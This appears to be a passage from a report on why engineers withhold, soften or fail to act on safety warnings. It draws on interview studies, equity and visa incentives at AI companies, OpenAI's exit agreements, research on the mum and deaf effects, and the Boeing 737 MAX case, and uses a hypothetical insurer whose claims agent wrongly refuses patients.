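*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) reports a University of Manchester interview study of AI and software engineers in startups, large technology companies, financial services and university research teams. The engineers could readily name the risks of the systems they built, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and found it in every participant, whatever their experience, specialism or type of company. One engineer said that "all of the concerns are valid" but that "none of them get raised".

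The study identifies five causes:

- Engineers work far from the people their systems affect.
- Companies hand ethics over to tools and checklists.
- Leaders reward speed over rigor.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements they have no training to make.

In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu says engineers described workplaces where "raising concerns costs you professionally" and where the work that ethics requires goes unrewarded. In Malone-Gawu's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), nine practitioners similarly described pressure to put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection.

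Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins may go too far in concluding that more ethics training will not fix the problem. In the experiment described earlier, practitioners found more kinds of harm in their own projects after reading two striking stories, so at least some of them had been overlooking harms. People who agree to an interview about AI ethics have probably thought about it already, and they will have it in mind during the interview. Saying that the company stopped you is also more comfortable than saying that you did not try. The interviews are good evidence that engineers feel their employers punish or ignore work on ethics, but they can't show how much behavior would change if employers rewarded it. The researchers plan a larger survey.

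An October 2026 survey provides weak evidence that worries about career and pay keep AI workers quiet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares. If those percentages refer to the people who kept quiet, about a third of all respondents had held back partly because of their shares.

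The headline is about safety, but the question also covered concerns about accuracy and capability, and it counted anyone who had kept quiet even once in their career. The 82% who had kept quiet can therefore include people who usually speak up, which helps explain how the figure can be so high when 96% of the programmers in the secure-coding survey said they would probably raise a security concern.

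### Shares, visas and the next job

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Anyone who leaves normally forfeits their unvested shares, so an employee with a large unvested grant loses more than her salary if she is dismissed.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, when it had about 5,300 employees. Their shares and options were worth a combined $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the average at $43.9 million per employee.

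That average is misleading, because early staff hold much more than recent hires and some of the awards may belong to people who have left. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees each hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees each hold more than $100 million. If so, nearly half of the staff have less than $10 million. These totals also don't show how much an employee would forfeit by leaving, which depends on how much has vested.

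Even vested shares can give people a reason to keep quiet if they can't sell them yet. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), staff and other insiders could sell up to 315 million Anthropic shares on the first day, and further batches become available for sale over the next year. An employee who resigns keeps her vested shares, but she loses money if the price falls before she sells them. The price fell about 9% on the second day of trading, from $97.17 to $88.30. If a public warning lowered the price by 1%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000. Each colleague with the same holding would lose as much, and she might worry more about their losses than her own.

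At a private company, staff can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits it. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The company decides who may take part in such a sale, which gives it some power over staff even after they leave.

Some staff also depend on their employer for the right to live in the country. A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. A 2019 study by Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie compared temporary visa holders with similar American workers. Both groups changed jobs voluntarily at similar rates overall, but visa holders moved noticeably more once they got permanent residence. Hunt and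 Xie inferred that waiting for it had reduced their mobility by about 20%. Visas therefore seem to hold people back somewhat, though much less than is often assumed. The study measured job changes rather than willingness to object, and someone who would happily move to a better job might still be afraid of being fired for objecting.

The market for an engineer's next job matters too. An engineer who can test systems against a regulation probably has better prospects than one whose experience is in raising concerns. Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, reports that ethics roles fell from 58% of jobs in responsible technology in 2021 to 8% in 2025. Part of this fall came from rapid growth in technical compliance jobs, so the number of ethics roles may have fallen much less than their share.

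### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually strict agreement. It barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose vested shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

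OpenAI's terms were a much stronger deterrent to speaking out than ordinary vesting. An employee who dislikes what her company is doing can normally wait for some of her shares to vest, leave, and then say what she thinks. At OpenAI, speaking could cost her all the equity she had earned, however long she had waited.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave the company the power to take back vested shares. He may have signed them without reading closely, but then nobody had pointed out a very harsh term to him. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticize it.

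Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, had refused to sign. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's wealth. He kept the shares because OpenAI changed its policy. His refusal, and the reporting that followed, helped free colleagues who had signed.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had barred criticism of the company. It said it was removing the terms and that people who had signed could still raise safety concerns.

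Some of the pressure has eased since then. OpenAI said in 2024 that former staff could take part in its share sales on the same terms as current staff. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the six-month wait before new employees' shares begin to vest, partly so that they would take risks without fearing dismissal before any shares had vested. David Robinson resigned in September 2026 and then attacked OpenAI's culture in a national magazine, which shows that former staff can now do so. Legal protection from retaliation has changed too, but a contract can deter someone who doubts that the law covers her or who can't afford to find out.

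### What happened to people who objected

The best-known figures on what objectors lose come from a 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the financial regulator did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

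The insurer's engineer can't take 82% as her own chance of losing her job, because the study covers frauds serious enough to become public at very large companies, and she would be telling a manager about an error rate. The study leaves out people whose managers listened and fixed the problem before it became a scandal, and people whose employers pushed them out before anyone learned what they knew. The figure also relies on employees' own accounts of their treatment, and some may have left for other reasons.

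Surveys of ordinary employees avoid some of these problems, but their results vary widely. In a 2013 US survey by the Ethics Resource Center, 21% of people who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. Its successor organization put the figure at 79% in 2020, a rise so large that it more likely reflects changes in how the survey was run than changes in how employers behaved. Both figures also count everything from being snubbed to being fired, so they give only a rough idea of the risk to someone's job.

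Dyck and colleagues also found that money can encourage people to expose fraud. In health care, where people who reveal fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is hard to explain if only unusually principled people come forward.

### What objecting would cost the engineer

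Suppose the insurer's engineer has $600,000 of unvested shares. She thinks she has a 5% chance of losing her job this year if she says nothing and a 15% chance if she objects to the launch. Objecting therefore costs her an expected $60,000 in shares. If she would also lose $100,000 in salary while looking for another job, the expected cost rises to $70,000. These probabilities are invented, and the real ones depend heavily on her manager.

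Patients would gain much more than she would lose. The wrong refusals cost them about $3.1 million a year, so even if her objection had only a 20% chance of getting the agent fixed, it would be worth about $620,000 to them in the first year. But none of that money goes to her, so someone who cared only about their own finances would stay silent. Someone who cared about strangers one-tenth as much as about themselves would find it a close decision.

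Expected losses also understate the risk to someone with little other wealth. Suppose losing a given percentage of her wealth hurts the engineer equally, however rich she is. The extra risk is then as bad for her as a certain loss of about $97,000 if she has $200,000 apart from the shares, but only about $63,000 if she has $5 million. Objecting is therefore easier for a richer engineer, even with the same shares at stake.

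Waiting until the shares vest may not help much, because many companies retain staff by granting them more shares, so she may always have a large sum still to come. If she gets no new grants and her shares vest evenly over four years, the amount at risk will halve to $300,000 after two years, and so will the expected cost.

Owning shares should also give her a reason to prevent scandals, which would lower their value, but this incentive is usually far too small. If the insurer is worth $10 billion and the refusals would eventually wipe $100 million off its value, she would lose 1% of her $600,000 in shares, or $6,000. Even if objecting were certain to prevent the scandal, it would save her only a tenth of what it costs her.

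The insurer can change the calculation cheaply. If finding the fault gave her a 30% chance of a promotion worth $200,000 over her career, her expected gain would be $60,000, which would cancel the risk to her shares. A manager known for listening could do the same by reducing the extra risk to nearly zero.

### Bargaining power, and people who gave up the money

Some AI staff have much more power than the insurer's engineer. Companies compete fiercely for the best researchers, who can probably find another job quickly. Brookings, a US research institute, argues that these people could influence the industry if they organized, but notes that leaders control the budgets and that others replace those who resign.

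In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees can have when they threaten to leave together. After the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and he was back within days. However, they were defending their chief executive, and a pending sale of staff shares depended on the company's survival. Organizing 700 people around a demand that would lower the value of their shares is much harder.

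Wealth can also make people freer to leave. On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked whether its newly rich staff would go (*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). Earlier research suggests that some will. Using US census data, Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie found that more employees left for startups after their company went public. Their explanation is that employees with money can take more risks. But joining a startup is an ordinary career move, and we don't know whether wealth makes people equally willing to confront their employer.

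A few people leave even when it means giving up a large sum. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said this left him with nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Based on career incentives alone, we would have expected him to wait the two months, though he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could probably afford the loss better than most.

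Others criticize their employer and stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This suggests that Anthropic tolerates criticism well, at least from someone so senior. A junior engineer on a visa, with most of her shares unvested, has less reason to expect the same treatment, so an auditor shouldn't take a few outspoken senior researchers as proof that others feel free to speak.

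## Why warnings are withheld, softened or ignored

Suppose the insurer's engineer decides that objecting is worth the risk to her job. She tells her team lead about the 300 wrong refusals a week. The team lead should tell the head of claims, who should tell the executives who can delay the launch. Any of them might say nothing, pass on a milder version, or hear the warning and carry on. If the warning has a 70% chance of getting through each of those three conversations, it has only a 34% chance of getting through all of them.

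### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) traces the name to Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, whose 1970 laboratory experiment found people more willing to pass on good news than bad. Later experiments found the same in many settings. People may stay silent to protect themselves, to spare the listener or to follow a norm about what one says, so silence doesn't always come from fear.

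Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested the effect on troubled software projects. They varied how much harm would follow if participants kept quiet and how badly people on the project had behaved, and asked separately about reporting inside and outside the organization. The results broadly supported the theory that people first decide that somebody ought to report the problem, then that they are personally responsible for doing so, and that feeling responsible makes them less reluctant to report it.

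Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the study almost exactly in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*. They also found that people who thought somebody ought to report the problem felt more responsible for doing so, though only inside the organization. But the participants who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the reverse of the original result. Worse wrongdoing also did not make people feel significantly more responsible. They suggest that company scandals and the laws that followed may have changed people's attitudes. If the newer result is right, making the engineer feel responsible for the refusals may not be enough to get her to tell her boss.

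In Park's own experiments on what makes a problem seem worth reporting, participants imagined knowing about a serious fault in a software project. They thought the potential impact was greater if the fault would affect many people, but whether it would injure those people or cost them money made no significant difference. The engineer may therefore be more likely to speak up if she thinks of 15,600 patients a year than if she thinks of a 3% error rate. People with stricter moral standards were more willing to report. People who generally like talking to others were not more willing, so a manager shouldn't rely on the most talkative members of a team to report faults.

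People may also report bad news more readily if they can avoid blame for it. In *Reporting bad news on software projects*, Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) ran a role-playing experiment in the United States and South Korea and gave some participants a chance to shift the blame. This had a significant effect on the Americans' willingness to report, but not on the Koreans'. Without that chance, the two groups did not differ significantly. At the insurer, the engineer may find it easier to report the refusals if she can blame the supplier's language model, but she will then be tempted to leave out her own team's mistakes.

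All of these experiments asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin instead interviewed 40 employees about what they had done. Eighty-five percent had at some time said nothing to a boss about a problem they thought important. These problems included colleagues' and bosses' competence, badly run processes, pay and ethical problems. The most common reason for staying silent was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, and many also worried about damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment. A promise not to punish anyone would therefore address only some of their reasons.

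Many people also follow rules about speaking up that they have never tested. James Detert and Amy Edmondson described these rules in 2011, after interviewing nearly 200 people at a large technology company and carrying out several further studies. They identified five common beliefs:

- The boss will take criticism of a project or procedure personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
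- You should never go over your boss's head.
- You should never embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

People often bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, or from dealing with parents and teachers. The beliefs helped predict who kept quiet even after the researchers allowed for other influences, such as how the current boss behaved. Someone who always obeys such a rule never finds out whether it is wrong, so a new manager who welcomes bad news may wait a long time to hear any. The rule about solid data can be especially harmful. If the agent is already running, it will wrongly refuse another 900 claims while the engineer spends three more weeks checking her figures.

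Even people who feel safe speaking up may leave a fault for their colleagues to report. Maryland Smith (2019), the University of Maryland's business school, describes three studies, including experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. When several employees knew about a problem, each was less willing to raise it, even after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would help. So the eight engineers at the insurer could all trust their manager and still not tell her about a problem.

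### How bad news gets milder on the way up

A warning can become weaker as it is passed up an organization, even if nobody lies. The engineer might write that the agent wrongly refuses 3% of valid claims, or 300 a week. Her team lead, who doesn't want to sound alarmist, reports 97% accuracy on valid claims and "some refusal errors". The head of claims then tells the executives that the agent performs well and that the team is managing a few edge cases, so they don't learn that hundreds of patients will go unpaid.

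Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied biased status reports in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. An article on the blog Shyam's Slide Share Presentations (2014) describes a study of 56 experienced software project managers, who wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so more than 40% of all reports were too optimistic and less than 20% were too pessimistic.

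Both kinds of bias do damage. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 30 of them in serious trouble. Suppose also that those percentages apply equally to healthy and troubled projects, and that any bias that could change a project's verdict is large enough to do so.

| | Manager reports that it is healthy | Manager reports trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 70 healthy projects | 56 | 14 |
| 30 troubled projects | 12 | 18 |

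Executives who believe the reports will miss 12 of the 30 troubled projects. They will also find that 14 of the 32 projects reported as troubled are fine. The managers of those 14 may have reported trouble to get more time or staff. After a few false alarms, executives may start to doubt the accurate warnings too.

In a survey of 561 project managers, projects with better reporting tended to perform better, and optimistic bias was the kind of distortion that reduced the quality of reports. The correlation doesn't establish that honest reports make projects succeed, since managers of successful projects have less to hide.

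Some managers appear to go further than softening warnings and conceal problems. In 1988 AMR Information Services, a sister company of American Airlines, set out to build a travel-reservation system called Confirm with Marriott, Hilton and Budget Rent-a-Car. AMR cancelled the project in 1992 after spending $125 million against an original budget of $55.7 million. Its chairman admitted to the partners that people managing the project had "apparently deliberately concealed" important technical problems. According to Park, several members of the project team apparently knew about the problems and did not disclose them in time.

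### Why managers hear a warning and carry on

Executives can also fail to act on bad news that has reached them, which researchers call the deaf effect. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes a role-playing experiment in which participants were willing to pull back from a troubled project if they thought the bad news was relevant. That judgment depended on the credibility and gender of the person reporting it. Considering credibility is reasonable, because some people raise false alarms, but the person's gender has no bearing on whether the project is failing.

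Information systems auditors are employed partly to report trouble, yet in interviews about real projects they have described both the mum effect and the deaf effect. One junior auditor said that telling an executive vice president to end his favourite project would be "career suicide". Another had raised an alarm in an earlier job and "wound up standing on the unemployment line". The rules people follow about speaking up are therefore sometimes based on experience.

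Some of the auditors' warnings worked. One auditor found deciding to speak up so hard that he thought about quitting, but he warned that a new system could crash the company's core business processes, and the company stopped the project. In another company, outside auditors told the chief information officer and the chief financial officer that they would walk out unless the project changed, and it did. Outside auditors could take that risk more easily because they depended less on the company.

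Other companies promised to study the problem or set up a task force, then did nothing. One auditor wrote many reports and took the problem as high as possible. In response, managers took the auditor out to lunch, expressed their appreciation and said they no longer needed the auditor's services.

Executives sometimes ignored a warning because other people had told them something more optimistic. One auditor thought the executives didn't believe how serious a project's problems were because the head of information systems, an operations manager and the project manager were all giving them different information. Three reassurances may seem more persuasive than one warning, even if all three come from the same status report.

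Suppose an executive thinks there is a 30% chance that a project is in trouble. Each independent reassurance halves the odds of trouble, and an auditor's warning multiplies them by four. If three people reassure the executive and each reassurance is counted separately, the chance of trouble after the auditor's warning is about 18%. If the executive realizes that all three read the same report and counts them as one reassurance, the chance is about 46%. Asking each person how they know could therefore change the decision.

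Gogoll argues that technical staff have a particular credibility problem. Organizations assign expertise by job, so they believe a developer about how a system behaves but may not believe them about how that behavior affects people. A useful warning often covers both. As it passes between departments, people split it up, reword, postpone or dismiss it.

The engineer might say that the agent wrongly refuses 3% of valid claims and that most of those patients are too ill or too tired to appeal. The head of claims accepts the 3% figure because it falls within the engineer's expertise, but he asks customer service about the patients. Customer service replies that there have been very few appeals, which reassures him even though the engineer predicted this.

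Gogoll's argument is theoretical, so it gives no estimate of how much credibility a warning typically loses. But it fits OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update, when the company trusted its measurements over its expert testers' doubts. Gogoll also concludes that a new reporting channel would achieve little by itself, because a manager can still discount the person who sent the warning.

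### What happened to the warnings about the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing engineers asked several of the right questions about the 737 MAX's flight-control software before it contributed to two crashes that killed all 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail what happened to those questions. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on company emails and interviews with managers.

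The software, called MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly unless the pilots knew how to stop it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. A version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and could act only once per activation, so Boeing knew how to build a safer one.

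| Date | What someone noticed or asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether to rate the fault as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognize it in time | Boeing chose a rating that did not require a second sensor |
| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor |
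| June 2016 | After MCAS worked against a pilot on a test flight, the same engineer recommended looking into its repeated activation | A review meeting agreed on a small adjustment |
| June 2016 | An engineer asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading | A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately |
| June 2016 | Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague didn't think so, except that the pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the plane badly out of balance |

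The 2012 rating mattered because guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, states that the failure of a single part should not be able to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophic rating would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor. Boeing instead assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within four seconds. A later review by aviation authorities found no studies to support the guidance on pilot response.

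MCAS also became more powerful after the early questions. In March 2016 Boeing let it act at lower speeds and move the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that tilts the plane up or down, by as much as 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

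Participants in the June 2016 meeting called their small adjustment an "easy fix". They also discussed a false sensor reading, but concluded that other systems would react to the failure and that there was "no need to redesign". Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage the condition with well-understood techniques. During the crashes, the other systems set off so many alarms that they added to the pilots' confusion. Boeing had, in effect, relied on pilots to manage the risk and left MCAS dependent on one sensor.

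Boeing's test pilots were especially dismissive of the engineer's concerns. This fits Gogoll's account, because people naturally trust a pilot over an engineer about what pilots can handle. But unlike most airline pilots, the test pilots knew that MCAS existed.

Important facts also did not reach the people with the most authority. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign, told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the advice of the engineers, none of whom he supervised.

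The FAA also lacked information. Boeing says it told the agency many times that MCAS could now act at low speeds. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about the 10-second test, although Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf, knew about it. Boeing said no rule required it to share the documents.

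In 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, the employees responsible for representing the regulator. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from their employer, and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey was not specifically about MCAS.

In a draft safety survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA employees who responded believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them. As in the 2003 interviews, many people seem to keep quiet because they expect nothing to change.

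### Why people at Boeing kept working

Boeing had strong financial reasons to finish the plane quickly and keep pilot training cheap. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 an engineer asked for an extra speed indicator, which pilots could have compared with the other readings. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because the indicator might have made simulator training necessary.

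Many engineers may have kept working because they believed the answers they received. The engineer who asked about the sensor in December 2015 was still studying test data and raising concerns six months later. If experienced colleagues explain that a problem is minor, it is reasonable to stay on the project. A project of that size raises a huge number of questions, most of which probably have good answers. The emails also look far more alarming now than they would have in 2016. Boeing is still partly at fault, because one of its own simulator tests had contradicted the assumption that pilots would respond in time.

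In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, was worried about rushed work there. He wrote to the general manager of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane, and got a meeting five weeks later. Pierson testified that he said the military would temporarily stop production if it had such problems, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production. Acting on Pierson's warning might not have prevented the crashes, because he was worried about factory work and not about the flight-control software, MCAS.

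The three research traditions explain some of what people at Boeing did better than others.

| What people did | The explanation that fits best |
|---|---|
| In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system | Incentives. Their records mention higher costs and "a greater certification and training impact" |
| A colleague said that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty | An honest mistake, as far as anyone can tell |
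| The June 2016 meeting decided against a redesign | Misplaced confidence in pilots. Cost pressure and the wish to finish the plane may have encouraged it |
| Teal approved the redesign without knowing how it could fail | Scattered knowledge, and the problem of many hands |
| Authorized representatives did not tell the FAA about the 10-second test | Possibly fear, or a belief that it wasn't their responsibility because no rule required it |
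| A manager rejected Pierson's request to stop production | Incentives, if Pierson's account is accurate |

Escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project, explains little here. Boeing was committed to the 737 MAX, but the plane was selling very well, so it didn't look like a failing project. Boeing could also have fixed MCAS without abandoning it.

None of the three traditions explains why Boeing kept recording the 10-second result. Moral disengagement would lead engineers to use a euphemism, but Boeing's engineers wrote "catastrophic" in one document after another. They may have copied it from each version to the next without thinking, in which case they had stopped noticing the problem.

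Boeing also prepared a notice to airlines about a faulty alert on the 737 MAX, but never sent it. The alert should tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagree, but it did not work on most of the planes. Boeing complained to the supplier in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the faulty alert. The alert was not officially critical to safety, which may explain the delay. But someone at Boeing evidently thought that airlines should know, and sending the notice would have cost almost nothing. Fear of embarrassment could explain why Boeing held it back, but there is no direct evidence of that.

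### Signs of trouble in an AI team

An auditor can look for signs that a team's warnings are failing, but each sign may have an innocent explanation.

| Problem | Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People withhold warnings | Engineers privately describe a serious fault that appears in no written record | They found it this week |
| People withhold warnings | Leaders usually learn about faults from customers | The faults appear only in real use |
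| People soften warnings | "300 patients a week" becomes "edge cases" in the report to executives | The executives have the full figures elsewhere |
| People soften warnings | A project's status is green for months and turns red just before launch | A late test found something new |
| Leaders ignore warnings | The same fault comes up at several meetings, and each ends with a plan to study it | The fault is hard to reproduce |
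| Leaders ignore warnings | The team marks a risk as "managed" without changing the system | Somebody outside the system now reliably catches the errors |

The right fix depends on whether a team's warnings are being withheld, softened or ignored. An anonymous channel may bring out warnings that people are withholding, but it won't help much if leaders already know about the fault and have decided to live with it. An auditor can look for the problem by asking an engineer and an executive separately to name the system's worst fault. If the executive has never heard of the fault the engineer names, someone is withholding or softening the news. If both name the same fault and nobody is working on it, leaders have received the warning and are ignoring it.

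A risk marked "managed" needs particular care in AI teams, because they often rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots. Suppose the insurer's records list the risk of wrong refusals as managed because a clerk reviews refusals. The agent refuses 1,500 claims a week, including the 300 valid ones, and a careful review takes ten minutes. A clerk who does nothing else for 40 hours can review 240 refusals, or 16%. If she chooses them at random and never makes a mistake, she will catch about 48 of the wrong refusals, and the other 252 will still reach patients.

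The auditor should ask how many wrong refusals reached patients before the review began and how many reach them now. If nobody has counted them, the team has no good reason to say the risk is managed.

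## Deciding whether to stay, object, refuse or leave

The insurer's engineer has told the head of claims about the 300 wrong refusals a week, but he still plans to launch on time. She can keep building, take her objection to someone more senior, refuse to work on the launch, or resign. Staying is easiest, and people in her position can usually give a responsible-sounding reason for it, sometimes a good one.

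### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. Trucks were taking much of their business, even on very long routes, yet the railways did not improve. Hirschman suggested that the customers who cared most about good service, and would otherwise have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. The government covered the railways' losses, so the lost revenue put little pressure on managers.

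An employer can lose its critics in the same way if they can easily find other jobs. Say four of the insurer's eight engineers each have a 30% chance of reporting a serious fault, and the other four each have a 5% chance. The chance that at least one reports it is about 80%. If two of the more outspoken four leave and their replacements each have a 5% chance of reporting it, the overall chance falls to 64%. If all four are replaced this way, it falls to 34%, even though the engineers who stayed are as likely to report the fault as before.

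Hirschman used the word loyalty for an attachment that keeps people in an organization for a while, so that they try to change it before leaving. But someone who would never leave has little to bargain with. Voice therefore tends to work best when leaders believe that their critics could leave but would prefer to stay.

Loyalty can also trap people. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues gave them a recognized role as in-house doubters, which eased their consciences but made their objections predictable and easy to discount. He also noticed that when an organization does great public harm, its members may feel more needed the worse it gets, and so never find the right moment to leave.

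### What 115 software engineers did about their concerns

In summer 2022, Widder and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, what they did about them and how it ended. The 115 respondents had been coding for 17 years on average. Their most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

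The researchers sorted the concerns by how much of the organization's purpose they called into question. The smallest were about bugs, like the error in the crane simulations. Others were about a single feature, a whole product, or the organization's reason for existing, as with the payday lender. Larger concerns were harder to resolve, because a better design doesn't address an objection to a product's purpose.

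Even small concerns went unaddressed when leaders would not put resources into a fix. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track workers' locations, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed switching the tracking off whenever workers left the site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the idea as too much work.

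In a case much like the insurer's, a consultant had to write software that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people certain kinds of insurance. The consultant, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", so that somebody could check properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

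| What people did | When it worked | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a technical fix | The company already wanted the system to be right | Managers or clients would not spend anything on it |
| Argued from the company's interests | A researcher steered a project away from identifying faces by saying the team was too small for it | The harm was how the company made money |
| Worked slowly or badly on purpose | One person built a deliberately poor tool for evading spam filters | Leaders learned nothing about the objection |
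| Asked for another project | The person was senior, or the company had plenty of other work | The original project carried on |
| Gave an ultimatum | An engineer refused to rush out a hospital update, and managers reconsidered whether they needed it | The person was easy to lose |
| Resigned or turned the work down | The project depended on that person | The company hired someone else |

Working badly on purpose is the worst choice for the insurer's engineer. It is dishonest, and a sabotaged claims agent would probably refuse more patients.

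Money, dependants, visas and relationships at work limited what people felt able to do. Several found it harder to object to a friendly boss, and one found it easier while working remotely, because he cared less what his manager thought of him. Objecting could also be miserable. The consultant quit more than one job over ethical concerns, and was once so upset that he threw up in the parking lot before work. Another interviewee used the staff directory to find colleagues with similar worries and started discussion groups with them. Only two participants mentioned unions, although one said that managers take an ultimatum more seriously when they might lose many people at once.

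Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems won't achieve much unless the engineers also have the power to get them fixed. Their evidence supports this for people who had already spotted a problem. It can't show how often each action works, because the sample was self-selected. The researchers recruited through Twitter, message boards, a programming site's blog and a developer meetup, and asked for people's concerns. Failures are probably overrepresented, since an engineer whose manager quickly fixed a fault may not remember it as an ethical concern. Some of the successes are also guesses, as when one person believed that a project had collapsed after they left but had not seen it happen.

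### The insurer's first year

The engineer can compare her choices by how many patients she expects the agent to refuse wrongly in the 52 weeks after the planned launch date. Suppose that raising her objection with someone more senior has a 20% chance of halving the error rate at launch. Suppose also that leaving would delay the launch by six weeks, because nobody else understands her part of the system. Staying but refusing to work on the launch would have the same 20% chance of halving the error rate, and would delay the launch by two weeks while a colleague takes over.

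| Choice | Expected wrong refusals |
|---|---|
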